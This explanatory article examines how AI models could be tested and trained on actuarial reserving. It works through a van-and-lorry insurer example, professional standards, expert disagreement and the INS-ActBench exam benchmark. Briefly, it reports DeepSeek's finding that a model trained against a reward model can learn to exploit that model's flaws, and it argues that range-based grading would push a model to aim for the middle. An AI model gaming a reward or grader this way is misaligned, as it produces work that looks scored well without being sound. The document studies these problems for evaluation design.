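# Evaluating AI on actuarial judgement when there is no answer key

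## What actuaries estimate and how AI models are usually scored

Actuaries estimate the cost of uncertain events such as car accidents, storms, illnesses, early deaths and long retirements. Most work for insurers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Actuaries* (2025), counted about 30,200 US actuarial jobs in 2023, 78% of them in finance and insurance. Actuaries often estimate payments that are years away, so nobody can check the estimates when the insurer needs them. Two competent actuaries can also reach different estimates from the same data. Both facts make it hard to test whether an AI model does this work well, because testers usually score a model by comparing its answer with a correct one written beforehand.

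Actuaries' work differs by field. Property and casualty insurance, called general insurance in Britain, covers cars, buildings and legal liability. *Practice areas*, a guide from Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), lists its specialisms as reserving, rating and capital modelling. A reserving actuary works out how much the insurer still owes on accidents that have already happened. A pricing (or rating) actuary estimates the claims on policies not yet sold so that the insurer can set a premium. Life insurance actuaries estimate how long people will live, from factors such as age and tobacco use. Pension actuaries test whether a fund will have enough money to pay its members' benefits. Life insurance and pensions account for nearly half the profession, according to Oxford University Careers Service's *Types of employers*.

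The difficulty is clearest in reserving. *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (Friedland, 2010), a textbook for trainee actuaries, explains that an insurer, unlike a manufacturer, may not know the true cost of what it sold until years, possibly decades, later, but must publish accounts in the meantime.

Actuaries usually group claims by accident year, the calendar year in which the events behind them happened, whenever people report them or the insurer pays them. *Relative Unpaid Claims Loss Reserving* (2021) describes this as the most common way to organise past data. If a driver injures a cyclist in December 2026, the cyclist sues in 2028 and the two sides settle in 2031, the whole cost belongs to accident year 2026. The ultimate is the total cost of an accident year's claims once the insurer has settled them all. The reserve is the estimate of what the insurer still has to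 pay, which is the ultimate less payments so far.

A development factor is the ratio by which an accident year's claims total grows from one age to a later age. In an example from SIGMA Actuarial Consulting Group's *Understanding Loss Development Factors* (2011), one year's claims total $1,225,750 after 12 months. Multiplying by a factor of 3.12 gives an estimated ultimate total of $3,824,340, more than two thirds of which is projection.

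The average growth of claims in earlier years gives the actuary a starting point for the factor. But the insurer may since have changed how it sets reserves on individual claims, or started a safety programme, in which case the actuary has to decide how far the old averages still hold. For SIGMA Actuarial Consulting Group, this decision calls for judgement "beyond simply following a formula". Actuaries use "actuarial judgement" to mean their choices of data, method and assumption where calculation alone does not settle the figure. (Psychologists use the same term for prediction by formula.) *Actuarial Judgment Elevated* (2026), an essay in the Society of Actuaries' magazine, The Actuary, classes setting defensible assumptions and prudent margins as judgement rather than prediction. It argues that knowing when to override a model takes years to learn and "cannot be extracted from a dataset".

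A bad estimate can harm an insurer long before the actual claim costs are known. Friedland describes how a reserve that is too low makes past business look cheaper than it was, so the insurer cuts its rates. The lower rates attract customers, and the insurer sells more of a product that loses money, which may eventually threaten its solvency. A reserve that is too high can lead the insurer to raise rates unnecessarily and lose customers.

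### From answer key to reward

In a standard test, an AI model responds to a prompt and a grader compares the response with an answer key, which is a set of correct answers fixed before the test. The grader may have to accept an answer written differently from the key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reproduces the instructions for its mathematics grader, OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 received the question, the correct answer and the response, and had to reply yes or no. Under these instructions, a response of 5.656854249492381 passes where the key has 4√2, but −5 fails where the key has 5. The grader does not need to know who asked the question, where the numbers came from or what happened afterwards.

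Developers can also use the mark in training as a reward signal, a score that makes the scored behaviour more or less likely. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on the training that follows a model's first pass through large amounts of text, distinguishes methods partly by their judge. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model form, and preference tuning uses a learned judge to teach it taste. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned judge with a program that computes the reward automatically, such as a software test or an exact-match check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, and gave the model a fixed reward when a checking function found its response correct and nothing otherwise.

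*ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop. The training system draws a question, and the model generates several responses. A verifier assigns 1 to each response it finds correct and 0 to the rest. The system then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the rewarded ones more likely and others less likely, and moves on to another question.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave the details of one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 responses. The model had to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as inside a box, where a simple rule could find it and check it. For programming problems, a compiler helped to run the code against prepared test cases. The training algorithm then compared each response with its siblings:

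A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the response's reward, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of 16. DeepSeek also rewarded format, but suppose only correctness counts and 4 of the 16 responses are right. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the model shifts towards whatever the four right responses had in common. If all 16 are wrong, no response beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Over the training run, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

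### Why mathematics and code came first

That run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses to mark. At that volume, what a developer can train on depends on the cost of each check. A script that compares two numbers costs almost nothing to run, and mathematics and programming had large stocks of problems that a script could mark.

In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. He expected models to improve quickly at mathematics and code, which meet these conditions, and more slowly at tasks that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense. By the end of that year, in a review quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), he was calling verifiable rewards the "de facto new major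 stage" of training.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei, also an AI researcher, is more specific about what makes a task easy to train on. For such a task, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, and many checks can run at once. The results closely match the quality of the solutions and can rank them as well as pass or fail them. Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by writing an answer key or test cases in advance, which they can then reuse for any number of responses.

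The speed of evaluation matters even within software. *DeepSeek-R1* reports little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering, as opposed to short competition problems, because each evaluation took too long.

A reserve estimate does badly on three of Wei's properties. Competent actuaries disagree about what makes a good estimate, the outcome takes years to arrive, and a single very large court award can leave a careful estimate far from the outcome. It does better on the other two. Once the outcomes are in, a computer can score thousands of estimates together, and the distance between each estimate and its outcome gives a graded mark. Wei's comparable example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test.

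### The argument that actuarial work cannot be graded

In 2026 the actuarial software company Tesora AI applied this line of thought to actuarial work in *Jagged Intelligence for Actuarial AI*. It argues that models are strong where a grader is easy to build and weak elsewhere, and that most actuarial work falls in the weak region. No script can establish whether an actuary selected the right development factor, because that depends on the data behind the factor, the mix of policies behind the data, the line of business and the insurer's past behaviour. Tesora says correctness in this work "isn't local", so a grader who has only one prompt and one response cannot judge it. A developer would want a signal closer to "did this number survive three months of regulatory scrutiny without being changed", but Tesora thinks nobody knows how to turn that into something a model could learn from. It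 concludes that models can't be trained to do work that can't be graded.

The company illustrates the danger with an error in the trend, the yearly rate at which an actuary assumes claims costs will grow. A model picks 4.2% where 6.8% was right. No test fails, and the number goes into the proposed rates and then the filing with the regulator. The error shows up three years later, when claims take a larger share of premiums than the insurer planned. Over three years of growth, the lower trend gives a projected cost about 7% below the higher one.

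Tesora is a five-person company, founded in 2025, that builds AI agents for actuaries at insurers and reinsurers, according to its investor's profile, Y Combinator's *Tesora*. Its essay ends by recommending specialised software around a general model, which is close to a description of its own product. Tesora therefore has a commercial reason to argue that the large AI developers will not solve the problem on their own. It is also inconsistent on the central point. It first writes that reward signals for actuarial work do not exist and are not on the way, but later writes that the signal "is there" and that the developers lack the economic motive to use it.

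The argument contains four claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

No answer key exists for the ultimate of a recent accident year, because the payments have not happened yet. The policy mix and the insurer's history, which Tesora also finds missing from the prompt, are in the insurer's files, and a tester with access could give them to both the model and the grader. Some actuarial tasks, such as exam questions, have ordinary answer keys, and the Casualty Actuarial Society, the North American body for property and casualty actuaries, has its own benchmark project. Many old accident years are also almost fully settled, so their ultimates are nearly known.

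Where no answer key exists, experts might be able to supply one, but Tesora objects to the cost of paying people to grade millions of attempts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a median wage of $60.47 an hour for US actuaries in 2024. By a rough estimate, at that wage and ten minutes a response, marking as many responses as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run produced would take nearly 890,000 hours and cost about $54 million. Reviewing a reserve properly would take far longer than ten minutes. But experts need not mark every response by hand if they can write the key, or a list of criteria, in advance. The more serious obstacle, which Tesora does not raise, is that two good actuaries might write different keys.

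Friedland describes delays of years and decades, which supports the claim that outcomes come too late to guide a model's training. Tesora's preferred signal would arrive after three months of scrutiny, but it measures whether an estimate survives that scrutiny rather than whether it is accurate. In the company's own example, the 4.2% trend went into the filing and nobody caught the error for three years. A reward for surviving scrutiny would have taught the model to pick 4.2% again.

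Unlike the other three claims, the remaining claim, that training is therefore blocked, also requires the premise that a model can learn only from an easy and reliable check. Developers already train models without one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, states that standard verifiable rewards fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks, and reviews methods that base the reward on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading open-ended work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, finds that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, and that training on human preferences remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks.

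DeepSeek did this too, but with limits that partly support Tesora's claim. For general requests, it used a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer. It used the reward model only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it found that with longer use the model being trained could learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example of a task where a dependable reward is hard to build, and leaves open how to scale up reinforcement learning on such tasks. For actuarial work, this suggests that a developer without a reliable grader can still train a model but has to stop early, which is a weaker claim than Tesora's.

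## One reserve estimate worked through, and why actuaries reach different answers

Tesora's main example of a choice that a script can't grade is the development factor. An invented case shows what the choice involves, with figures small enough to check by hand.

An insurer that covers vans and lorries for businesses needs a reserve for one accident year, 24 months after that year began. It charged $40 million in premiums for the year and has paid $12.0 million in claims so far. Claims handlers have estimated the remaining cost of each open claim, and these estimates, known as case reserves, total $8.0 million. Payments plus case reserves give reported claims of $20.0 million.

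That total will probably rise. Some injured people have not yet made a claim, and handlers often raise a case reserve as they learn more about an injury. In the five previous accident years, reported claims grew between 24 and 36 months by factors of 1.18, 1.20, 1.22, 1.30 and 1.35, oldest first. The insurer's actuary expects them to grow by a further factor of 1.20 between 36 months and the last settlement.

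### Two standard methods

Walker and Littmann (2013) write in *Applications of Reserve Ranges and Variability in Practice* that actuaries most often use the chain-ladder and Bornhuetter-Ferguson methods.

The chain-ladder method assumes that this accident year will grow as earlier ones did. The actuary sets out reported claims in a table, with a row for each accident year and a column for each age, and divides each figure by the one before it in the row. The results are the growth factors. The actuary then picks one factor for each step in age, often an average of the past ones. The five-year average for the step from 24 to 36 months is 1.25. Multiplying by the remaining factors gives the ultimate, and subtracting payments gives the reserve:

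ultimate = $20.0m × 1.25 × 1.20 = $30.0m

reserve = $30.0m − $12.0m = $18.0m

Of that $18.0 million, $8.0 million is already in the case reserves and $10.0 million is for growth still to come.

The method scales up everything in the starting figure. A $1 million claim opened the day before the cut-off would have raised the estimated ultimate by $1.5 million, even though one large claim is weak evidence that others will follow.

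The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method avoids this by estimating future growth from the premium. The actuary starts with an expected loss ratio, the share of premium that the insurer expects to pay out in claims. At 65%, the expected ultimate is $26.0 million. The two growth factors multiply to 1.50, so at 24 months an accident year has typically reported 1/1.50, or two thirds, of its ultimate. The remaining third of the expected $26.0 million is $8.67 million, which the actuary adds to the claims reported so far:

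ultimate = $20.0m + $26.0m × (1 − 1/1.50) = $28.67m

The reserve is then $16.67 million. Under this method, the late $1 million claim adds only $1 million to the ultimate. The method in effect gives two thirds of the weight to the chain-ladder answer and one third to the prior expectation, and the weight on the prior expectation shrinks as claims mature.

Insurers appear to lean towards the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method. *Ignorance of Crowds* (2022) compares US insurers' posted reserves with estimates from both methods, using claims from the first year of each accident year, and finds that the reserves tend to track the Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimates.

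The expected loss ratio is a judgement too. Walker and Littmann say an actuary might take it from the insurer's pricing plan, the results of similar companies, or older accident years adjusted for later changes in prices and claims costs. If the insurer has a history of missing its planned price rises, the actuary may choose a higher ratio. At 70%, the ultimate in the example would be $29.33 million.

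The two methods differ by $1.33 million even though they use the same data and growth factors and neither calculation contains a mistake. Averaging the growth factors over a different period also changes the estimate. Walker and Littmann note that one actuary may take a five-year average as the best guide, while another may reasonably prefer three years or seven. The three-year average here is 1.29, which gives a chain-ladder ultimate of $30.96 million.

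### Two readings of the same five factors

Taking an average assumes the past factors are interchangeable, but the last two are much higher than the first three, and the actuary has to decide why.

In Estimate A, the actuary attributes the rise to a change inside the claims department. Suppose a new claims manager told handlers to set higher case reserves on serious injuries, and they worked through the open files over two years. Accident years that reached 36 months in that period had low case reserves at 24 months and higher ones a year later, so their factors jumped even though the claims would cost no more in the end. The current year's $20.0 million already includes the higher case reserves, so the actuary expects it to grow by a factor of 1.20 between 24 and 36 months, the average for the three years before the change. The ultimate is $28.8 million.

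In Estimate B, the actuary attributes the rise to litigation. More claimants hire lawyers, cases take longer, and claims that handlers used to settle in the second year now stay open and become more expensive in the third. These trends have not ended, so the actuary expects the factor to stay at 1.325, the average of the last two, which gives an ultimate of $31.8 million.

| Estimate | Factor, 24 to 36 months | Ultimate | Reserve |
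|---|---|---|---|
| Bornhuetter-Ferguson, 65% loss ratio | 1.25 | $28.67m | $16.67m |
| Estimate A (stronger case reserves) | 1.20 | $28.80m | $16.80m |
| Chain ladder, five-year average | 1.25 | $30.00m | $18.00m |
| Chain ladder, three-year average | 1.29 | $30.96m | $18.96m |
| Estimate B (longer litigation) | 1.325 | $31.80m | $19.80m |

Estimate B's reserve is $3.0 million, or 18%, above Estimate A's. Claims would equal 72% of premium under A and 79.5% under B, so the choice also affects what the insurer charges next year.

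Nobody can tell from the claims table alone whether handlers have re-estimated unchanged injuries or lawyers have made the claims more expensive, because row totals rise in the same way in both cases. Switching to the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method doesn't settle the question either. With the same two factors, it gives ultimates of $27.9 million and $29.6 million. The gap is smaller only because the method relies partly on the 65% loss ratio, which is probably too low if litigation really is lengthening.

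The example also understates the disagreement by giving both actuaries the same factor of 1.20 after 36 months. Less growth should remain after that age if case reserves are now stronger, and more if cases are taking longer to settle. With later factors of 1.15 for A and 1.25 for B, the ultimates would be $27.6 million and $33.1 million.

### What the grader would need besides the table

The most useful missing fact is whether handlers changed how they set case reserves. The claims manager may know. If not, the actuary can look at records outside the table. If handlers only raised their estimates, payments and the share of claims closed at each age should be much the same as before, while the average case reserve should be much higher. If litigation is the cause, fewer claims should have closed by 36 months. The $12.0 million paid is of little help without the amounts paid on earlier accident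 years at the same age.

The US standard for this work is the Actuarial Standards Board's *Property/Casualty Unpaid Claim Estimates* (2007), or Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) No. 43. Under it, an actuary should consider whether claims staff have changed their practices in ways the data do not yet reflect. The actuary should also consider outside conditions, such as judicial decisions, that qualified actuaries in the field generally know about. According to the Actuaries Institute's *UK Unit Urges*, a British taskforce similarly advised actuaries in 2006 to understand how handlers set case reserves, track changes in policy wording, and talk to underwriters and claims handlers before making important assumptions.

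A change in the mix of business could explain the rise without either of the two stories. Suppose van claims always grow by a factor of 1.15 between 24 and 36 months, and long-haul lorry claims by 1.45. If lorries made up 10% of reported claims in the oldest year and two thirds in the latest, with the right shares in between, the combined factors would be 1.18, 1.20, 1.22, 1.30 and 1.35. The right factor for the current year would then depend on that year's share of lorries. If the insurer has since stopped covering most of them and the share is back to 10%, the factor is 1.18. If the share has reached 80%, the factor is 1.39, higher than Estimate B assumes.

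A grader also needs to know what the estimate is for. In ASOP No. 43, the Actuarial Standards Board asks the actuary to identify the purpose and the "intended measure", which might be a mean, a median, a high estimate or a stated percentile. It adds that "best estimate" is not a sufficient description, because it describes the quality of the figure without giving its objective. Suppose an actuary thinks there is a 70% chance that A's reading is right and a 30% chance that B's is. Ignoring all other uncertainty, the mean reserve is $17.7 million, the median is $16.8 million and the 75th percentile is $19.8 million. Each figure is correct for its own measure, and a prompt for "the reserve" does not specify which measure is wanted.

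The Board's drafting committee first proposed a default measure, the "actuarial central estimate", which is roughly an average that leaves out remote or speculative outcomes. The proposal drew more comments than any other part of the draft. Some respondents feared that leaving out remote outcomes would make estimates too low, while others wanted a default that allowed for caution. Because opinions differed so widely, the committee dropped the default and kept the term as one of several examples.

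Earlier selections also matter. Suppose the actuary chose 1.20 last year and the factor turned out to be 1.35. Keeping 1.20 now needs an explanation, but someone who sees only a single prompt, without last year's history, would not know to ask for it. ASOP No. 43 calls for actuaries to disclose changes in assumptions that they believe materially affect an updated estimate, and the reasons as far as they know them. The British taskforce, however, warned of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an earlier figure when conditions have changed.

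What information an actuary should use can depend on the estimate's dates. The Board's example is an estimate as of 31 December 2005 that uses data to 30 November and other information up to 17 January 2006. If the claims manager announced the new case-reserve policy on 20 January, an actuary working to those dates could not have known about it, and it would be unfair for a grader who knew about the policy to mark the actuary down for leaving it out.

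A tester could put all of this in the prompt, but someone would have to collect it for every test case. The facts might also support opposite conclusions, for instance if handlers raised their case reserves in the same year that the courts slowed down.

### What professional standards allow

An actuary who chose A and an actuary who chose B could both be following the rules. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Introductory Actuarial Standard of Practice* (2013), or ASOP No. 1, recognises that reasonable differences may arise when actuaries project the effects of uncertain events (section 2.9). It adds that there will often be a range of reasonable methods and assumptions, and that two actuaries could follow the same standard and "reach different but reasonable results" (section 2.10). The standards do not dictate a single approach or require a particular outcome (section 3.1.4).

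This permission has limits. The standards bind actuaries working in the US, and a breach can lead to discipline. Under ASOP No. 43, assumptions should have no known significant bias towards a figure higher or lower than the intended measure, and they should not contradict one another. An actuary would fail the second requirement by using 1.20 for growth to 36 months on the ground that litigation had not changed, then raising the later factor because litigation had lengthened. A grader could catch the contradiction without knowing the right reserve.

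Under ASOP No. 43, reasonableness also depends on what the actuary knew or could reasonably have foreseen at the time, so an eventual cost of $31.8 million for the year would not make Estimate A unreasonable. Professional acceptability is therefore a different test from accuracy against later claims. The wording may change, because the Actuarial Standards Board has approved a proposal to revise the standard, according to its *ASB Annual Report 2025*.

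ASOP No. 36 covers a related task, the formal opinion an actuary gives on the reserve in an insurer's accounts. The current version, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Property/Casualty Loss, Loss Adjustment Expense* (2024), treats a reserve as a "reasonable provision" if it falls within the actuary's own range of reasonable figures, each of which could come from an analysis that follows the standards. A reserve below that range is deficient and one above it is redundant. In either case, the actuary must state the nearest amount they consider reasonable.

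The reasonable range therefore depends on which actuary signs the opinion. If the insurer in the example books $16.8 million, the actuary behind Estimate A will call it reasonable. The actuary behind Estimate B, if unwilling to go below $17.8 million, will call it deficient. ASOP No. 36 covers a similar conflict. An actuary who uses someone else's analysis and reaches a materially different conclusion should, when practical, contact the people concerned to understand the reason for the difference. The two actuaries could then find out that one had spoken to the claims manager and the other to the insurer's lawyers, but a grader with a single response cannot make such inquiries.

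### How far experts differ in practice

The best-known measurements of disagreement in insurance are of underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman measured how much underwriters disagreed at a large insurance company, and the exercise became a central example in *Noise*, his book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

The company prepared realistic cases like those its underwriters handled every day. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes about 50 specialists putting a dollar value on a case in which a financial firm wanted insurance against fraud. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives the number as 48 and the date as 2015. To measure disagreement, Kahneman took two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their premiums by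 the average of the two. He told Contagious' *Expert Perspectives* that the company's executives had expected a difference of about 10%.

The median difference was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. If one underwriter asked for $10,000, a typical second underwriter would have asked for about $17,600 if higher, or about $5,700 if lower. Claims adjusters at the same company differed by a median of 43% when deciding payouts on identical claims. When 828 senior executives in various industries later answered the question, their median expectation was again 10%.

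On the same measure, the reserves in Estimates A and B differ by 16% and the ultimates by 10%. These invented gaps are smaller than the underwriters' 55%, but real reserving actuaries should also differ by less than the underwriters did. The underwriters priced single risks, at one company, from written descriptions, while actuaries estimating a reserve work from the totals of many claims and use the same few methods.

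The claims adjusters' result is more relevant to reserving, because similar staff estimated the $8.0 million of case reserves in the example. Individual handlers' errors would partly cancel over hundreds of claims, but the effect of a new instruction that shifted every handler's estimates in the same direction would not. Estimate A is based on the assumption that such a shift happened.

There is less evidence about actuaries themselves. In *Bias, guess and expert judgement in actuarial work*, a British working party (Tredger, Lo and colleagues, 2015) concluded that expert judgements can significantly influence results but vary greatly in quality. It warned that the term "expert judgement" can lend credibility to little more than a guess. For *How do companies develop a range of reserves*, Brenden and Patel (2012) spoke informally with reserving actuaries, mostly consultants. They reported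 that significant differences between two analyses can often be traced to the tail factor, which covers growth beyond the ages in the table, but they did not measure how large the differences are. A controlled study would give many actuaries the same claims file and record their reserves, as Kahneman did with premiums.

Some of the difference comes from the actuaries rather than the evidence. Stein and Stein, in *Sources Of Bias And Inaccuracy In The Development Of A Best Estimate*, describe each actuary as a kind of estimator, with settings fixed by ability, personality and experience. They also list pressure from the client's business interests as a cause of error. One actuary might pick 1.20 because the insurer wants a good year, and another because of the claims manager's memo, but a reviewer can't tell which from the figure alone.

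People disagree about whether such a spread means that several answers are right or that most are somewhat wrong. The actuary Richard Gauthier took the first view in PricewaterhouseCoopers' *Alberta Insurance Rate Board (AIRB) Submission* (2006). He wrote that different judgements on the same facts can lead to significantly different rates, all actuarially sound, and that "only the passage of time" can confirm which was more right. The Insurance Bureau of Canada had commissioned the letter for a regulator's deliberations, and Gauthier argued in it against imposing one set of assumptions on every insurer, so his client had an interest in the view that several answers can be right. Kahneman takes the second view. He argues that two underwriters in one company who quote different prices for the same risk cannot both be quoting the price the company wants, and he calls this unwanted variation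 noise.

The dispute matters for grading because, if most of the spread is independent error, a tester could average many actuaries' estimates and use the result as an answer key. Averaging would remove much of the effect of personal habit, but it would not supply missing facts. Suppose ten actuaries see only the claims table, and six choose Estimate A and four choose Estimate B. Their average reserve is $18.0 million, which fits neither account of what happened. *Ignorance of Crowds* also raises the possibility that, in the extreme, the crowd's wisdom is just a shared prior expectation that ignores the new claims data, an error that averaging cannot correct because everyone makes it.

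### Whether a reasonable range can serve as the key

A tester might still propose an answer key that gives a reasonable range for the reserve instead of a single figure. Actuaries could agree on the range, and a script could check whether a response falls inside it.

Checking whether a reserve falls within a range works well for catching gross errors. A range of 10% either side of the $18.0 million chain-ladder reserve runs from $16.2 million to $19.8 million. A model fails if it omits the growth after 36 months (giving $13.0 million), doesn't subtract payments ($30.0 million), or subtracts reported claims instead of payments ($10.0 million). Some bad work still passes. A model that multiplied the $12.0 million of payments by 1.50 and called the product the reserve would have made two mistakes and still reached $18.0 million, the centre of the range.

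Estimates A and B also pass, though B only narrowly. But the result depends on the width of the range, and actuaries set the width in different ways. Brenden and Patel applied six methods of setting a range to one insurer's workers' compensation claims, for which they had selected a reserve of $288.8 million. The narrowest range was about $18 million wide and the widest about $79 million. The table shows the results when a tester applies these ranges, as percentages of the reserve, to the invented $18.0 million reserve.

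| How Brenden and Patel set the range | Width | Range around $18.0m | A ($16.8m) | B ($19.8m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary a few key assumptions | −3.0% to +3.2% | $17.5m to $18.6m | Fails | Fails |
| Choose full low and high sets of assumptions | −6.2% to +6.0% | $16.9m to $19.1m | Fails | Fails |
| Mack's statistical formula | −7.7% to +6.6% | $16.6m to $19.2m | Passes | Fails |
| Spread between standard methods | −9.1% to +7.8% | $16.4m to $19.4m | Passes | Fails |
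| Flat percentage | −10% to +10% | $16.2m to $19.8m | Passes | Passes |
| Repeated resampling of past data | −14.5% to +12.9% | $15.4m to $20.3m | Passes | Passes |

The percentages would be different for motor claims, and part of the spread arises because Brenden and Patel took the 5th and 95th percentiles for the resampling method but the 25th and 75th for Mack's formula. Even so, a tester would have to pick a method and a percentile convention, and the choice could decide who passes. The rules of thumb Brenden and Patel quote do not settle this, since A passes and B fails under the 7.5% rule for commercial motor, while both would pass under the 10% rule for general liability.

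Walker and Littmann also found no common standard for the sensitivity tests that many actuaries use to set a range. In their worked example on motor data, changing growth factors and expected loss ratios within reasonable limits moved the reserve by 7%. Repeating the exercise with data from ten insurers, they generally got 3% to 6% for personal motor liability, 6% to 10% for general liability and 8% to 12% for home insurance. They think a range based only on "judgment" is increasingly hard to defend to auditors and regulators.

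The centre of the range is as contentious as its width. If the actuary who made Estimate A writes the key and allows 10% either way, the range runs from $15.1 million to $18.5 million and B fails. If the actuary who made Estimate B writes it, the range runs from $17.8 million to $21.8 million and A fails. Gauthier suggested that Alberta's regulator could collect the assumptions in every insurer's filing, work out an average and a reasonable range, and question the outliers. A test-maker could do the same with many actuaries' estimates. No single actuary would then set the range, but the test would penalise an actuary who noticed something the others missed.

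A grader must also avoid treating the range as a forecast of the final cost. Brenden and Patel distinguish a range of reasonable estimates, which covers the central figures actuaries might defend, from a range of possible outcomes, which also includes good and bad luck with the claims themselves. In Walker and Littmann's worked example, the ends of the reasonable range matched the 20th and 80th percentiles of possible outcomes, so if their model is right, the final cost would fall outside the range about 40% of the time.

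If A and B both pass, the script gives them the same mark, so the range doesn't measure how well either handled the question that needed judgement. During training with DeepSeek's group comparison, the model learns nothing from a question if every response falls inside the range. If some responses fall outside, the model's safest policy is to aim for the middle, so it would learn to take the five-year average every time, even when the claims manager's memo is in the prompt.

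Distance from the centre is a poor basis for marking these responses, because the $18.0 million centre comes from an average that both actuaries rejected. Marking by distance would favour Estimate A, which is $1.2 million away, over Estimate B, which is $1.8 million away. Stein and Stein quote another possible tie-breaker, a draft accounting rule of the US insurance regulators' association under which an insurer records the midpoint in the rare cases where no point in a range is better than any other. For A and B that is $18.3 million. This gives the accounts a definite figure, but it does not make the midpoint more accurate than either estimate.

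Under ASOP No. 43, an actuary should tell the client when reasonable alternative assumptions would materially change the estimate, and try to discuss the effect. Graders could mark this too, though a script that checks only for a single number would miss it. A response that gave both readings, said they differ by $3.0 million and asked whether handlers had changed their case reserves would meet that standard better than one that gave only $16.8 million or $19.8 million.

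A tester can also include evidence that favors one estimate. Suppose the file contains the claims manager's instruction to raise case reserves, along with records showing that the average case reserve jumped while payments and closures kept their usual pace. Estimate A then has better support, and a grader can mark down a response that chooses 1.325 without addressing that evidence. The grader doesn't need to know what the accident year will cost to judge how the response used the file.

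## Tests built from exams and classification tasks

Examiners have long tested actuaries with questions that have one correct answer, and several research groups now test AI models the same way. The van and lorry insurer's reserving problem would need some changes to fit this format.

An examiner could supply the claims figures and the five past growth factors, tell candidates to use the simple average up to 36 months and 1.20 after that, and ask for the reserve. The answer is $18.0 million. A multiple-choice version would include the results of common mistakes as wrong options, such as $30.0 million for not subtracting payments. The question has a single answer only because the examiner told candidates to use the simple average, the choice on which Estimates A and B differed.

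The examiner also decides which facts the candidate needs and puts them all in the question, so the candidate doesn't have to think of asking the claims manager about case reserves. A candidate who answers with a single letter cannot warn that another reasonable assumption would add $1.8 million.

Fixed-answer questions can still test the principles behind a judgement. For example, an examiner could state that handlers raised their case reserves while payments and closures kept their usual pace, and ask whether the five-year average will make the ultimate too high or too low. The correct answer is "too high", but a candidate who knows this might not notice the change in a real file, or know what to do if other evidence pointed the opposite way.

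### Exam papers from 16 associations

In July 2026 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published *INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026), a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, with 12,050 items. They started from more than 100,000 questions set by 16 actuarial associations, then dropped about 40% for being over five years old and another 35% as duplicates or near-duplicates. They also favoured calculations, which make up 88% of the questions in the knowledge part of the benchmark.

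That part has 9,749 multiple-choice questions with one correct option each. A second part has 1,149 questions about business cases, with supporting documents that average 58,000 tokens, or more than 40,000 English words. These business-case questions required open answers in the original exams. Chen and colleagues rewrote each one as a list of statements, and a model has to select every true statement and no false ones.

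In one case, an airline plans to expand abroad. Its finance team has compared buying planes with upgrading its existing ones, and needs an independent review of the calculation to obtain a loan. A human reviewer might challenge the cash-flow forecasts or the cost of capital. The rewritten question instead lists eight statements about the airline's past debt, equity and dividends, six of them true, and a model that finds only five of the six gets no marks.

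The remaining 1,152 questions are practical tasks, in which a model fills in spreadsheet cells or writes code in R, a statistical programming language. A numerical answer passes if it is within 0.2% of the answer key. On the insurer's $18.0 million reserve, that would allow an error of $36,000. Estimate A is off by $1.2 million. Even an estimate that used a geometric average of the five factors instead of a simple one would exceed the allowed error by about $3,000. This tolerance works only if the question specifies every choice of method.

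Experts in actuarial science and computing checked the questions and revised 9.65% of them. They spent about a minute on each knowledge or case question, which left little time to go back to the case documents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that converting subjective questions "may reduce the openness of real professional judgment", and that the benchmark leaves out dealings with clients and updates to earlier work.

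For comparison, five people trained in actuarial science answered a sample of 300 questions, 100 from each part. One had a doctorate, three had master's degrees and one was an undergraduate. Each spent about 20 hours on the test, with Excel, R and electronic textbooks but no internet access. The table gives their average scores and those of three of the nine models. The models answered the full set of questions.

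| | Knowledge | Cases | Spreadsheets and code | Average of the three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 56.3% | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 55.5% | 67.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.1% | 43.3% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| Five humans | 84.4% | 79.6% | 84.9% | 83.0% |

The weakest human scored 72% on cases, well above every model. The best human scored 92% on knowledge, slightly below GPT-5.5. These are mid-2026 models, and newer ones may do better.

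Models score lower on cases than on knowledge questions partly because of the marking. When Chen and colleagues gave half credit for incomplete selections, GPT-5.5 rose from 56.3% to 64.3% on cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 55.5% to 69.5%, putting Gemini ahead. They conclude that models tend to miss correct options rather than choose wrong ones. The scores fit that conclusion for Gemini but not for GPT-5.5. Assuming that half credit went only to responses with no wrong options, about 16% of GPT-5.5's responses were incomplete and 28% contained an error, compared with 28% and about 17% for Gemini.

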